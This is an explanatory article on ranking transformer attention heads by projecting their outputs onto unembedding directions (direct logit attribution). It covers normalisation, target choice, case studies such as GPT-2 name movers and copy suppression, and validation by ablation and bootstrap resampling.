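# Ranking attention heads by projecting their outputs onto vocabulary directions, and testing the ranking by ablation

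## What an attention head writes and how the vocabulary matrix reads it

A transformer language model takes in a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the text. The model typically has dozens of layers, each containing small parallel units called attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A model with seven or eight billion parameters has about a thousand heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations trained networks perform, can investigate a single head with little computation. They compare the vector the head produces with the vectors the model uses to score tokens, and see which tokens the head pushes up or down. They rank heads by the size of that push towards an answer or a group of related words, then disable the highest-ranked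 heads and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the ranking would suggest.

### One token position, from embedding to logits

To process the last token of "The capital of France is", the model first looks up the token's vector in a table called the embedding matrix. Some models add a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A layer usually has two parts. The attention part holds the heads, and the feed-forward part (often called the MLP) is a small network that works on each position separately. Both take a normalised copy of the residual stream as input and add their result back. Because they can only add to the stream, a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A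 Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the residual stream to a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Heads are the parts that move information between positions. For position $i$, a head multiplies the vector $x_j$ at every position up to and including $i$ by a value matrix $W_V$. It averages the results using attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one, and multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$:

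$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

The separate query and key matrices determine how strongly position $i$ attends to position $j$. The head therefore has two parts that can be studied separately. The query-key circuit determines where the head reads, and the OV circuit, the product $W_O W_V$, determines what it writes given where it attends.

A single head in a one-layer model might help complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" by attending back to "keep". What it writes depends only on "keep", so it raises the scores of "mind" and "bay" after both prepositions, which also gives some support to "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the one-layer models they studied.

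Where a head attends can also be a poor guide to what it writes, so ranking heads by attention can put the wrong one first. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates this with a question whose answer is the name "Yuki" and a passage that mentions the Eiffel Tower. In the example, two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower". One places a weight of 0.30 there but writes a vector almost unrelated to "Yuki". The other places a weight of only 0.08 there, yet its output adds 1.3 to the score for "Yuki".

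Attention heads write to the residual stream separately, though standard descriptions of attention obscure this. They stack the averaged value vectors of all the heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one large output matrix. Cutting that matrix into one slice per head gives an identical result, written as a sum with one term per head. Each term is a head output, the vector that one attention head adds to the residual stream after multiplication by its slice of the output matrix. This also holds in recent models, where several heads often share the same value vectors to save memory. Gema and colleagues point out that those heads still have their own output slices, so they can write different things.

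After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream to a standard scale and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row, called an unembedding direction, for each token in the vocabulary, or about 50,000 rows in the models that Elhage and colleagues used. A token's logit, or raw score, is the dot product of its row with the normalised residual stream (the sum of the products of their matching entries). The model then converts all the logits into probabilities.

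### Why the final state comes apart

Since every part of the model only ever adds to the residual stream, the final state at a position is a plain sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} h + \sum_{\text{layers}} m$$

Here $h$ is the output of a head and $m$ is the output of a feed-forward part. The dot product distributes over addition, so a token's logit also splits into shares, one for the embedding, one for each head and one for each feed-forward part.

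The smallest case is the one-layer model in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), which has no feed-forward parts. Its final state is the sum of the token embedding, the position embedding and the head outputs. A token's logit is the dot product of this state with that token's unembedding direction. As an invented example, suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the model has two heads, and the unembedding directions are (1, 1) for "Paris" and (1, −1) for "London".

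| Part of the sum | Vector | Share of "Paris" logit | Share of "London" logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Head A | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |
| Head B | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Final state | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 |

The table shows that head A is responsible for the model scoring "Paris" above "London". Head A raises the score for "Paris" by 2 and lowers the score for "London" by 2, while head B leaves "Paris" unchanged and raises "London", the wrong answer.

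The example leaves out the final normalisation. This is the one step that does not split as neatly into shares, because its scale depends on the whole sum. Elhage and colleagues show that this causes only a limited problem. Subtracting the average and applying the learned weights are fixed operations that one can fold into the neighbouring matrices. The only other operation is division by a single number for each position. If that number is held at its value from the actual run, the shares still add up to the logit, apart from a constant.

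### Two origins of the practice

The logit lens, introduced in a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, reads a model's internal vectors with the model's own vocabulary matrix. It applies the final normalisation and unembedding matrix to an intermediate vector, as though the network ended there. Applied to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, it gave a guess at the next token after every layer. The earliest guesses were sometimes nonsense, the middle ones were often words of the right kind, and the later ones settled on the model's actual prediction, in many cases well before the last layer. The architecture does not guarantee this pattern, since a model could store its intermediate results in a form that the unembedding matrix cannot read. In some models, the early layers do give unreadable results.

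The logit lens reads the accumulated state after a layer. It can show that "Paris" became the top-ranked token between layers 20 and 21, but a layer may have dozens of heads, and the logit lens does not separate their contributions.

A year later, Elhage and colleagues separated the residual stream into the contributions that sum to it. They acknowledge the logit lens as an earlier use of the same linear structure, but argue for studying these contributions rather than the stream itself, because each can be traced to the logits separately. One of their examples is an induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. They ran this head on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, projected its output at each position onto the unembedding direction of the actual next token, and called the result the head's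 "logit effect". They also analyzed heads without any text. Placing the embedding matrix before the OV circuit and the unembedding matrix after it gives a table of how attending to each token would change every output logit. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the table has 2.5 billion entries per head, too many to read in full.

Their models were deliberately tiny, with at most two layers and no feed-forward parts. Gema and colleagues have since applied a version of the method to models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. The method is now usually called direct logit attribution. It measures the part of a token's logit that comes straight from one head's output, without passing through later layers. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) presents it as an extension of the logit lens to single components, and further divides a head's contribution by source token to show which earlier words it came from. The step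 was standard by the time of *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which cites both origins and treats the projection of any module's output into the vocabulary as a direct reading of that module's contribution.

### Why rank heads at all

A model with a thousand heads has too many to inspect by hand, and most of them probably matter little for any given behaviour. A ranking narrows the search to a few dozen. It can help locate a behaviour, for example by finding the heads that supply country names or fetch facts from a long document, and it can help change that behaviour. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) ranked the heads of the language model Mistral-7B by how well the unembedding directions of country names could reproduce their outputs, then reversed the sign of the highest-ranked heads' outputs. Reversing eight heads, 0.8% of the total, made the model noticeably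 worse at trivia questions whose answer is a country, while its performance on other questions fell more gradually. The same procedure with a list of offensive words made the model's text less toxic. Gema and colleagues also suggest an engineering use, which they did not test. A model working through a long document has to store key and value vectors for every token, and one might keep them in full only for the heads that retrieve information and compress the rest.

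### Why a ranking needs an intervention

A head's share of a logit is the size of its direct contribution in one run of the model, which can differ from the effect of removing the head. In the two-headed example, the two are the same. Removing head A changes the final state to (2, −1), which lowers "Paris" from 3 to 1 and raises "London" from 1 to 3, so the model changes its answer, as the table implies. They match because the toy model has a single layer, so no later layer can respond to the removal. In a deep model, every later layer receives a residual stream without the head's output and may compute something different.

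A head with a large direct share may be dispensable because other heads do the same job, while a head with almost no direct share may be essential. An induction head, for example, finds the right position to read only because a head in the layer below has marked each position with the identity of the token before it. The lower head can do this without raising the correct next token's score at all, so a ranking by direct contribution could easily miss it, even though the induction head's copying would fail without it.

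Evidence from full-sized models supports this. Gema and colleagues also ranked heads by activation patching, which swaps internal activations between runs and records how the output changes. The two rankings shared only two of their top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and only three in Gemma-3-12B. They conclude that the heads they selected matter as a group, but that each head is not necessarily important by itself.

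The standard test is ablation, which means removing or replacing a head's contribution during a run and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. The simplest version multiplies the head's output by zero, while others replace it with an average. Researchers usually ablate several heads together. They disable the top-k heads, the k heads that score highest under a given method, and repeat the test for several values of k. Gema and colleagues ablated from 5 to 50 heads on a benchmark of questions about long texts, where the answer depends on the meaning of a passage rather than on matching words. On a measure of overlap with the correct answer, Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 before ablation, 0.321 with the top 5 heads ablated, and zero with the top 50 ablated. With random sets of heads of the same sizes ablated, it scored between 0.358 and 0.402.

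### Separate data for choosing and testing

Among a thousand heads, some will score highly on a small batch of prompts because of an accident of wording, and an ablation on the same prompts may seem to confirm the choice. Careful studies therefore choose heads on a discovery set and test the choice on a separate held-out set. Gema and colleagues evaluated their ablations on 800 trials not used in the scoring. Basile and colleagues picked their country heads with training questions from the trivia dataset and measured the effect on separate evaluation questions. In the toxicity experiment, they also left some offensive words out of the head selection, and these too became rarer in the model's output.

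A held-out set provides stronger evidence the more it differs from the discovery set. New trials from the same benchmark can show that a result doesn't depend on particular prompts, but not that it holds outside that benchmark. Gema and colleagues therefore tested the same 50 heads on two other long-text benchmarks that they had not used for scoring. In Qwen3-8B, ablating these heads lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on one and from 0.62 to 0.20 on the other. The transfer was less consistent in the other model families. On the first of these benchmarks, ablating heads chosen by an older attention-based method lowered accuracy more in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1.

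## Scoring a head by its direct push on a token

To rank heads, researchers give each one a score, usually its contribution to a target logit. To compute this score, they must decide how to treat the final normalisation and which token, or combination of tokens, to use as the target.

### The formula for one head and one prompt

Take the position from which the model predicts the next token. For a head with output $h$ and a token $w$ with unembedding direction $u_w$, the direct logit attribution is

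$$s_h(w) = \frac{\gamma \odot h}{\operatorname{rms}(x_{\text{final}})} \cdot u_w$$

Here $\gamma$ is the vector of learned weights in the final normalisation, one per dimension, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The divisor is the root mean square of the final state's entries, which measures the state's size. Most recent models normalise this way. GPT-2 and its contemporaries also subtract the mean of a vector's entries from each entry first, and the same subtraction applies to $h$.

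Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, applied this formula to whole attention and feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and checked in every experiment that the shares added up to the model's actual logit. The normalisation is easy to get wrong. The first version of the paper applied it twice when reading the last layer with the logit lens, and Rana reran the experiments to correct this and other errors.

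The score holds the divisor at its value in the actual run, although the head's own output helps determine the divisor. Suppose the final state's dot product with a token's direction is 30 before the division, one head supplies 6 of that, and the divisor is 10. The logit is then 3.0, and the head's share is 0.6. Subtracting the head's vector from the final state lowers the dot product to 24, but it also makes the state smaller. If the divisor falls to 9, the new logit is 2.67, a drop of only 0.33. A head that writes nothing in the token's direction can also change the logit this way. Its share is zero, but if subtracting its vector lowers the divisor to 9, the logit rises from 3.0 to 3.33.

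The gap can be large. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, computed both quantities for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 text sequences, using the logit of the correct next token. On average, the share with a fixed divisor differed from the effect of subtracting the head by 49% of the average size of that effect. After they fine-tuned the model to use a constant in place of each divisor, the difference fell to zero. However, the 49% measures error in the size of the scores, and heads can keep their order even when their scores are wrong by half.

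With a fixed divisor, the shares add up to the logit, so each head's share is the amount it contributed. Subtracting heads one at a time shows what the final step would do without each of them, but those effects no longer add up to the logit. On a single prompt, the fixed divisor is also the same for every head, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

Some studies therefore leave the normalisation out. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) ignores it when dividing a logit among heads and source positions. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) defends a relative score because normalisation affects all contributions within one example similarly. This is true of the divisor, but the weights $\gamma$ stretch some dimensions more than others, so leaving them out can change the ranking of the heads.

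### Normalising each head's output separately

Another method treats the head's output as if it were the whole final state and divides it by its own size. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024), which studies a model that continues sequences of vectors, scores heads this way.

Dividing each head's output by its own root mean square removes the information about how strongly the head writes. Suppose one head writes (0.1, 0.1), another writes (5, 3), and the direction for "Paris" is (1, 1). With a shared divisor of 1, the heads score 0.2 and 8. With separate divisors, they score 2.0 and 1.94, so the head that contributes almost nothing ranks first. The scores also no longer add up to the logit.

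Normalising each head's output separately does little harm when reading which tokens a single head favours, because dividing a vector by a positive number doesn't change the order of the tokens. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents software that lists the tokens a selected head promotes and suppresses most, and lets users switch the final normalisation on or off before projecting. The shared divisor is safer for comparing heads with one another.

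### Choosing the target

Because the score is a dot product, the target can be any combination of unembedding directions. The table shows how four invented heads would score against four targets: the direction for "Mary", the direction for "Mary" minus the one for "John", the average direction for 100 first names that include both, and that average minus the average for all other tokens.

| What the head does | "Mary" | "Mary" minus "John" | Mean of names | Mean of names minus other tokens |
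|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises every token by 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Raises every name by 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Raises only "Mary" by 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Lowers only "John" by 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

A score based on a single token's direction includes any amount the head adds equally to all logits. The head in the first row therefore scores 2 although it has no effect on the model's behaviour, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes that logits have no absolute scale for this reason. A single-token score also includes any general preference for common words. Comparing scores between tokens is unreliable too, because longer unembedding directions produce larger scores from the same head output.

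Gema and colleagues keep the single-token target but remove part of this background differently. They add up what a head contributes from the passage that contains the answer, then subtract what it contributes from an equal length of the surrounding text. This cancels any preference for common words that is the same wherever the head attends.

Subtracting a wrong token's logit from the right token's logit removes everything that raises both equally. A head that raises "Mary" and "John" equally, by making the model more confident that some name comes next, scores zero. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a term that is the same for every token, so the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out. *How to use and interpret activation patching*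 (2024) recommends the logit difference partly because it removes these shared effects, and also because it registers partial effects that do not change the model's top answer.

The difference can still reflect a head's preference for common names. If "John" is the more common name, a head with this preference will score negatively on this prompt and positively when the names are swapped. The score also cannot distinguish raising the right token from lowering the wrong one, as the last two rows of the table show. A positive total does not mean that the model gives the right answer, since a third token may outscore both. The two single-token scores are therefore worth keeping alongside the difference.

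When heads are scored on a concept rather than an answer, the target is usually the sum or mean of the directions for a list of words. Both give the same ranking for a given list, but the mean also allows comparison between lists of different lengths. The mean averages out the peculiarities of individual words but keeps whatever they share, including incidental features such as capital letters or high frequency. Subtracting the mean of a control list removes these incidental features if the control words share them too. The list mean can miss a head that raises some words on the list and lowers others. On a list of five countries, a head that raises "France" by 4 and lowers the other four by 1 each has a mean of zero, even though it may determine which country the model names.

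A sum of logits also doesn't measure how likely the model is to produce one of the words on the list. That probability is the sum of the words' probabilities, and one or two likely words usually account for most of it. A sum of logits gives every word equal weight, including obscure words the model would almost never produce.

Many words consist of several tokens, each with its own unembedding direction. The simplest solution is to use only single-token words, but this excludes many names. Rana used the first token of longer words, then repeated the main analyses on the 1,071 of 2,500 prompts whose target is normally a single token, and the main results held. However, the first token can be ambiguous. GPT-2 splits "Berkeley", when no space precedes it, into "Ber" and "keley", and "Ber" could begin other words as well. Gema and colleagues instead score each token of the answer at the step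 where the model produces it and average over the steps. This covers the whole word, but the later scores partly reflect spelling, since "keley" may take little further information to predict after "Ber".

Spelling variants raise a similar problem, because "Paris" with a preceding space, "Paris" without one, "paris" and "PARIS" are all different tokens. To measure how likely the model was to produce a word, Rana added the probabilities of up to eight variants. The closest equivalent for a head's score is to project the head's output onto the variant that fits the prompt, or onto each variant separately.

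### Signed and absolute rankings

Suppose a model favours "Mary" over "John" by a logit difference of 3.0. Three heads contribute +1.2, +2.4 and −0.9. The remaining 0.3 comes from the embedding, the feed-forward layers and many other heads, each contributing less than 0.05 in either direction.

| Part | Contribution | Share of the total | Signed rank | Absolute rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head B | +2.4 | 80% | 1 | 1 |
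| Head A | +1.2 | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| Head C | −0.9 | −30% | last | 3 |
| Remainder | +0.3 | 10% | – | – |

The two positive scores add up to 120% of the total because head C's score is negative. Head C ranks last by signed score and third by absolute value.

This matters when researchers ablate the selected heads as a group. If nothing else in the model responds to the ablation, removing heads A and B takes the difference from 3.0 to −0.6, and the model now ranks "John" above "Mary". Removing the top three heads by absolute score takes it only to 0.3, so "Mary" still ranks higher. Ablating three heads lowers the difference less than ablating two because the third head was pushing toward "John".

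Heads that support an answer should be ranked by signed score, unless the aim is to find every head that affects the answer, in which case an absolute ranking is better suited. Reporting the most positive and most negative heads separately avoids mixing opposite effects. The meaning of the sign depends on how the score is defined. In Gema and colleagues' work, a negative score indicates a head whose support for the answer comes mainly from outside the relevant passage. Ablating the 50 most negative heads did about as little harm as ablating random ones, but an absolute ranking would have put some of those negative heads near the top.

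### Name-moving heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known use of these projections is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), which studies GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads in 12 layers. The paper examines how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. It generates prompts from 15 templates with random single-token names and measures performance by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 prompts, this difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

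The researchers identified the important heads by intervention, then used projection to work out what those heads do. For each head, they replaced the signal it sends to the final state with the signal from a prompt containing three unrelated names, while holding all the other heads fixed. This differs slightly from direct logit attribution because the signal could still pass through feed-forward layers. Only a few late heads had a large effect. Replacing the signals of heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 (layer number first, counting from zero) sharply lowered the logit difference, while replacing those of heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

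Wang and colleagues suspected that the first three heads attend to a name and copy it to the output. Across 500 examples, they compared each head's attention to a name with the dot product of the head's output and that name's unembedding direction. The correlation was above 0.81. They left out the final normalisation here and acknowledged that the scores were therefore not properly scaled, but reported that more complicated approximations gave similar results.

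Wang and colleagues also tested copying without relying on where the heads attended. They took the model's internal vector for a name after the first layer, passed it through a head's OV circuit and the unembedding matrix, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for each of the three heads, which they called name mover heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For heads 10.7 and 11.10, they reversed the sign of the OV circuit and found the name in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. They called these two negative name movers because the heads lower the logits of the names they attend to.

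The full explanation involves 26 heads, including some whose influence a direct score would miss. For example, four S-inhibition heads act indirectly by making the name movers attend less to "John". Other heads, called backup name movers, take over when researchers disable the three original name movers.

Later researchers have used the study as a standard test case, sometimes changing the details. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such prompts right. This is lower than Wang and colleagues' 99.3%, probably because the criterion was stricter. Wang and colleagues only required "Mary" to outscore "John", and the correct name had an average probability of 49%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main groups of heads but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. The answer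 also describes the S-inhibition heads as suppressing the subject's logit, whereas Wang and colleagues found that they redirect attention. The circuit is now so well known that it is a weak test of whether an AI system can discover such heads itself.

Whether the pattern extends to other models is less certain. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads with a strong direct effect, but not all of them attended to the two names.

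### Negative scores and copy suppression

It seems odd that training would produce heads that push against the right answer. Wang and colleagues suggested that the negative heads might help the model hedge and avoid large penalties for confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more specific explanation.

They describe a process in three steps. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared in the text, as when "All's fair in love and" leads them to predict "love" again. The head responds to this prediction by attending back to the earlier "love". It then lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". In the indirect-object task, the name movers strongly predict "Mary", a word already in the prompt, so the head suppresses it in the same way. The head therefore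 gets a negative score on a correct answer, even though it improves the model's predictions on average.

Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens the head suppresses most. On real text, the same was true in 78% of cases where the head attended strongly to a word. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's output probabilities.

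That last figure depends on the measure. If the head's effect is measured by the absolute change in the model's prediction error on each token, copy suppression accounts for only 45% of it. Restricting many other heads in the same way also preserved more than half of their effect, although head 10.7 had the highest figure. The evidence that this head suppresses copying is strong, but the exact share of its effect that copy suppression explains is less certain.

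In 42% of the strongly attended cases, the source word was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. The most suppressed token was usually a related form, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". A score based on one exact token can therefore understate what such a head does. Common function words such as "of" and "the" were the main exceptions to the suppression, and their unembedding vectors tend to be shorter than average in GPT-2 small.

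Why training produces these heads remains unclear. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changed the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which fits with hedging, but McDougall and colleagues warn that this could be a side effect. They found similar heads in GPT-2 medium, where two of the three most negative heads on the name task matched the pattern. They also found weaker examples in the Pythia models.

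Negative contributions also occur when the user asks the model to avoid a word. Rana told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions without using the most natural word. On prompts where the model would otherwise have used the word at least 80% of the time, attention in the last layer lowered the word's logit by 1.2 when the model avoided the word and by 0.8 when it used it. The feed-forward part of the same layer raised the logit by 9.7 when the model avoided the word and by 12.4 when it used it, a larger difference than in attention. Rana did not divide the attention layers into heads, so it is unclear whether copy-suppression heads were responsible for the negative contribution.

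One head can also push in both directions, depending on the input. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examines a model that fills a Sudoku-like grid with digits. One of its heads lowers a digit's logit throughout a column that already contains that digit, and raises the logit when the column does not. The study found this by averaging the scores separately for the two cases. A single average over all the examples could have been close to zero, which would have put the head near the bottom of a ranking by absolute score.

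## Choosing the data: the weights alone, one prompt or many

A head can score highly on one prompt and close to zero on another, so a ranking depends on the data as well as the scoring formula. Researchers can score heads from the weights alone, from a single prompt, or from an average over many prompts.

### Scores from the weights alone

A head's OV circuit is the same for every prompt. Combining it with the model's two vocabulary matrices gives a table with one entry for each pair of a source token $s$ and a target token $t$:

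$$M_{s,t} = u_t \cdot W_O W_V e_s$$

Here $e_s$ is the embedding of the source token and $u_t$ is the unembedding direction of the target token. The entry for "France" and "Paris" is how much the head would raise the logit of "Paris" if it attended only to a position whose residual stream contained just the embedding of "France".

Elhage and colleagues built such tables for models with at most two layers. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the approach to all the weights of full-sized models, mostly GPT-2 medium. They left out the bias terms and the normalisation, arguing that normalisation changes the size of a vector but not its direction. They also ignored the attention weights, because these only determine the mixture of positions the OV circuit receives.

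In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) used the table to rank heads. They collected word pairs for 20 relations, such as country to capital or verb to past tense. A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs in which the target is among the highest entries in the source token's row. For most relations, they counted the top 10 entries, or the top 25 in the Llama-3.1 models, which have a larger vocabulary. They treated a head as implementing a relation if its score was at least 15%. Because the comparison stays within one row, a source token with an unusually long embedding cannot dominate the score.

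To check these scores against real runs, Elhelo and Geva gave the models prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded which tokens each head promoted at the last position. They first made each head attend only to the word itself. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the original scores and those measured in the runs was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations. With normal attention, the correlation was usually similar, but it fell from 0.67 to 0.36 for the relation between a word and its last letter. For the relation between a work and its location, it was about 0.45 either way.

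The scores also predicted some effects of ablation. When Elhelo and Geva disabled the heads in Pythia 12B that scored highest for the country-to-capital relation, the model's accuracy at naming capitals fell from 0.97 to zero. When they disabled random heads instead, it fell to 0.95.

Weight scores describe what a head would write after attending to a token. They don't include the query-key circuit, so they can't show whether the head attends to that token on a given prompt. In GPT-2 small, Elhelo and Geva recovered the known name movers and negative name movers, and found 25 more heads with similar operations that earlier work had not identified. Some of those heads may be active only in tasks other than the indirect-object task.

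The embedding is also an imperfect substitute for the head's real input. By layer 20, the residual stream at "France" contains the outputs of 19 or 20 earlier layers, and the original embedding may be a small part of it. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by using a name's vector after the first layer instead of its embedding. The weights-only approach is weakest for heads in early layers, which may write information that only later layers can turn into words. It also misses any operation that pairs of single tokens cannot express, such as one that depends on position. Source words made of several tokens are less of a problem. Elhelo and Geva tested them in 64 combinations of model and relation, and in 53 the correlation was at least about as high as for single-token words.

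A score computed from the weights alone has no sampling error from prompts, but it still varies with the choice of word pairs. For example, a head that maps only European countries to their capitals will score differently on a list of European countries than on a list of all countries.

### A single prompt

Running the model on a prompt replaces these assumptions with the head's actual attention weights and input. The score is then exact for that prompt, apart from the treatment of the final normalisation, but it is hard to know what caused it. If a head raises "Paris" after "The capital of France is", it may be retrieving capitals, promoting any word associated with France, or promoting city names whenever the text is about geography. Scoring the same head on "The capital of Italy is" and "The language of France is" would help distinguish these explanations.

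Prompt changes that seem irrelevant to the task can also affect which heads perform it. In the indirect-object task, the prompt can begin with "Mary and John" or "John and Mary", and "Mary" is the correct answer either way. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compared the two orders in GPT-2 small and found that head 3.2 carried a signal in one order that closely matched the signal of head 4.7 in the other. The name mover 9.9 had the same general role in both, but the signals it read differed greatly and pointed in partly opposite directions. A direct score might not reflect that difference, because the score depends on what the head writes.

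A head's score can also change within a single prompt if the answer takes several steps to generate. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) tracked how strongly heads appeared to retrieve information at each step of a generated text, and found that this varied widely from one token to the next. More heads took part over the whole text than a short fixed list would include.

### Averaging over a discovery set

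The usual remedy is to average the direct score over the $N$ prompts of a discovery set:

$$\bar{s}_h = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{p=1}^{N} s_h^{(p)}(w_p)$$

Here $w_p$ is the target for prompt $p$. This average is the mean logit-lens score. If the prompts vary in wording, the effects of each prompt's particular wording tend to cancel out.

If every prompt has the same target, such as the average direction for a list of countries, a head's mean score equals the score of its average output, apart from differences in the divisor. A head that adds the same push towards country names on every prompt can then score as highly as one that responds to the text. If the target is instead the correct answer to each prompt, the head's output must change with the answer to keep a high score.

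Averages can also hide heads that are rarely active or that change sign. The table shows four invented heads scored on 100 prompts.

| Scores on 100 prompts | Mean | Mean absolute score | Share of prompts with a positive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady head: +0.5 on all | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Rare head: +8 on 5, zero on the rest | 0.40 | 0.40 | 5% |
| Switching head: +3 on 50, −3 on 50 | 0 | 3.00 | 50% |
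| Lopsided head: +0.1 on 90, −2 on 10 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 90% |

The steady head has a higher mean score than the rare head, although the rare head may determine the answer on the five prompts where it is active. The switching head has the largest effect on 95 of the 100 prompts, but its mean is zero. Ranking by mean absolute score puts it first but does not show whether it helps or harms. The share of positive scores is also misleading by itself, since the lopsided head supports the answer on 90% of prompts but pushes against it on average.

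If the prompts fall into known groups, the best solution is to average the scores within each group. A head that responds only to questions about rivers would then stand out in the river group. Researchers can also search the scores for prompts on which a head is unusually active, but they need held-out prompts to confirm the pattern.

### Reporting uncertainty

A bootstrap estimates how much a mean might change with another sample of prompts. It draws $N$ prompts from the discovery set with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the mean. After perhaps a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the means form an interval. For the rare head in the table, this interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. It includes the steady head's mean of 0.5, so 100 prompts are too few to determine which head has the higher mean.

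The bootstrap cannot make up for prompts missing from the sample. If a head is active on 5% of all prompts, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. Every resample then gives a mean of zero, so the interval has zero width and the head appears certain to do nothing.

The resampled units should be independent. Gema and colleagues resample whole trials 1,000 times rather than individual answer tokens, which is sensible because the scores for two tokens of one name are likely to be related. The same reasoning applies to templates. A thousand prompts made from four templates cover many names but only four wordings, so resampling individual prompts will make the result look more general than it is.

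Gema and colleagues also calculate the share of trials in which a head scores above zero. In their illustration, a reliable head scores 3.8, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5, and is positive in 188 of 200 trials (94%). An unreliable head scores 0.2, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5, and is positive in 53% of trials.

To check how stable the selected group is, one can repeat the selection on every resample, record how often each head ranks in the top $k$, and measure the overlap between the selected groups. Separate intervals for each head do not show this stability. A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of heads two groups share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two lists of ten heads with eight in common have an index of 8/12, or 0.67.

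Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, recommend at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest calling a result stable only if its mean index is above 0.8. Two lists of ten heads typically need to share nine to meet that threshold.

### How much the prompt sample matters

The best recent evidence on sampling prompts comes from circuit discovery, which looks for the connections between model components that matter for a task. It usually scores a connection by how the output changes when the signal through it is replaced with one from an altered prompt. These scores measure causal effects and can include effects that pass through later layers, so the figures do not transfer directly to projections of head outputs. But both approaches then average scores over prompts and keep the highest.

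Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small separately for each prompt. The effect's standard deviation across prompts was often close to half its mean. Faster gradient-based approximations varied more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean.

When a component's score has a standard deviation across prompts of half its mean, a single prompt gives an unreliable estimate, but averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces the standard error to 5% of the mean. The selected group can still change a great deal if many components score close to the cutoff, because small errors can move them across it.

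Méloux and colleagues built circuits from bootstrap samples across three models and three tasks, and these circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. The average was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. The paraphrasing test left out one of the three tasks, which is one reason these averages don't show that wording matters less than sampling.

For one task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, combining scores by their median instead of their sum lowered the circuit's index with a reference circuit from 0.571 to 0.086, with the other settings unchanged. A median ignores any component active on fewer than half the prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

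Some of the instability comes from the scoring method. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the circuits found with each sample. The circuits overlapped at least as much under their revised formula for approximating causal effects as under the standard method, and often more.

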